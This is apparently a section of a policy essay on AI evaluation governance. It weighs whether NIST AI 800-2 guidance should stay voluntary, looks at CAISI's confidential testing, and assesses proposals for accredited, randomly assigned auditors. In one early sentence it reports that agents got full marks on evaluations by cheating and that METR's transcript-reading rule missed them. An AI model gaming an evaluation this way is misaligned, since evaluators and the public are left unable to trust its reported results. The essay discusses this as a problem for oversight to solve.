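### Whether the guidance should stay voluntary

The usual argument for voluntary guidance is speed. NIST published its draft and closed the comment period within two months, while the European Commission proposed the AI Act more than five years before its powers over general-purpose models began. NIST has since lost some of that advantage by leaving the draft unfinished.

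How easily a standard can be revised matters more than when it is first published. If a law had copied METR's 2024 rule on which transcripts to read, evaluators would have complied with it while missing agents that got full marks by cheating. METR and CAISI could change their methods as soon as they understood the problem, without waiting for a legislature.

Companies may also be more candid with an office that can't punish them. CAISI has tested models without their safeguards, and it reports its findings to the developer in confidence. A regulator might receive only the documents the law requires, after the company's lawyers had reviewed them. This greater candor is plausible but hard to check, because the confidentiality that encourages it also hides the results from everyone else.

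Voluntary schemes also attract members more easily. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the June order. But OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should continue to come from democratic institutions, with input from technical experts and the public.

Companies can readily accept voluntary schemes because they give up little by doing so, and this leads to selective adoption. A developer that follows most of NIST AI 800-2 will be tempted to skip the parts that could embarrass it. Adding an error bar takes almost no effort, but reporting the benchmarks on which a rival did better could lose it sales, even though that disclosure would help readers most.

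CAISI faced no penalty for omitting details from its own report on GLM-5.2, and a developer that omitted the same details would face none either.

The guidance also depends on who is in office. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day in office in January 2025. Seventeen months later, he brought back government review of models before release, this time as a voluntary scheme. CAISI has changed its name twice since early 2025 and lost two directors in 2026. An evaluator has good reason to hesitate before rebuilding its software around a document that the next director might drop. Congress can also repeal a law, but that takes longer and happens in public.

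On balance, it makes sense to keep the methods voluntary and make a short list of disclosures compulsory. Nobody yet knows the best way to elicit a model's abilities, so a rule on how to do it would soon be wrong. A requirement to state the model version, budget and number of attempts would remain useful however much the methods changed. It would also let buyers and researchers see who followed the guidance, which would discourage selective adoption.

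### Independent assessors and accreditation

The Federation of American Scientists has published two proposals for making outside checks more credible. In the memo on Executive Order 14409, it proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres to check the classified tests. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by MITRE. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and restrictions on outside work keep them financially independent of AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, after consulting the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency.

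This would guard against technical mistakes, and the centres would have no commercial reason to favour a developer. But they would be less independent of the government, because they work under contracts with the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. A centre that told the NSA its threshold was wrong would be criticising part of its main customer. The extra step would also take time, which could be a problem if the whole review has to fit into 30 days.

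The second proposal is more ambitious. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) calls for a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, fund their work with voluntary fees from companies, and assign auditors to companies, whereas under the Accord each company hires its own.

How an auditor is chosen can matter a great deal, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose four auditors are available, each with an independent 70% chance of noticing a particular serious fault. If the clearinghouse assigns one at random, the fault has a 30% chance of going unnoticed. If the company can find out beforehand how each would approach the job and hire the most lenient, that chance rises to 76% (1 − 0.7⁴), because only one of the four has to miss the fault.

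The plan's obvious weakness is that companies could opt out of the fees. Companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to opt out, unless customers or insurers insisted on an accredited audit. The clearinghouse would also need support in Congress. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Senate voted for a similar system to stop banks from choosing who rated their securities. The final law replaced it with a study, and the government never set up the system.

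Accreditation could start on a smaller scale within NIST, which already accredits laboratories that test products such as voting machines and encryption modules. Those laboratories must meet written requirements, and an assessor can check whether they do. But much of NIST AI 800-2 lists things for evaluators to consider. Before accrediting anyone against it, NIST would have to decide which of its practices an evaluator may skip.
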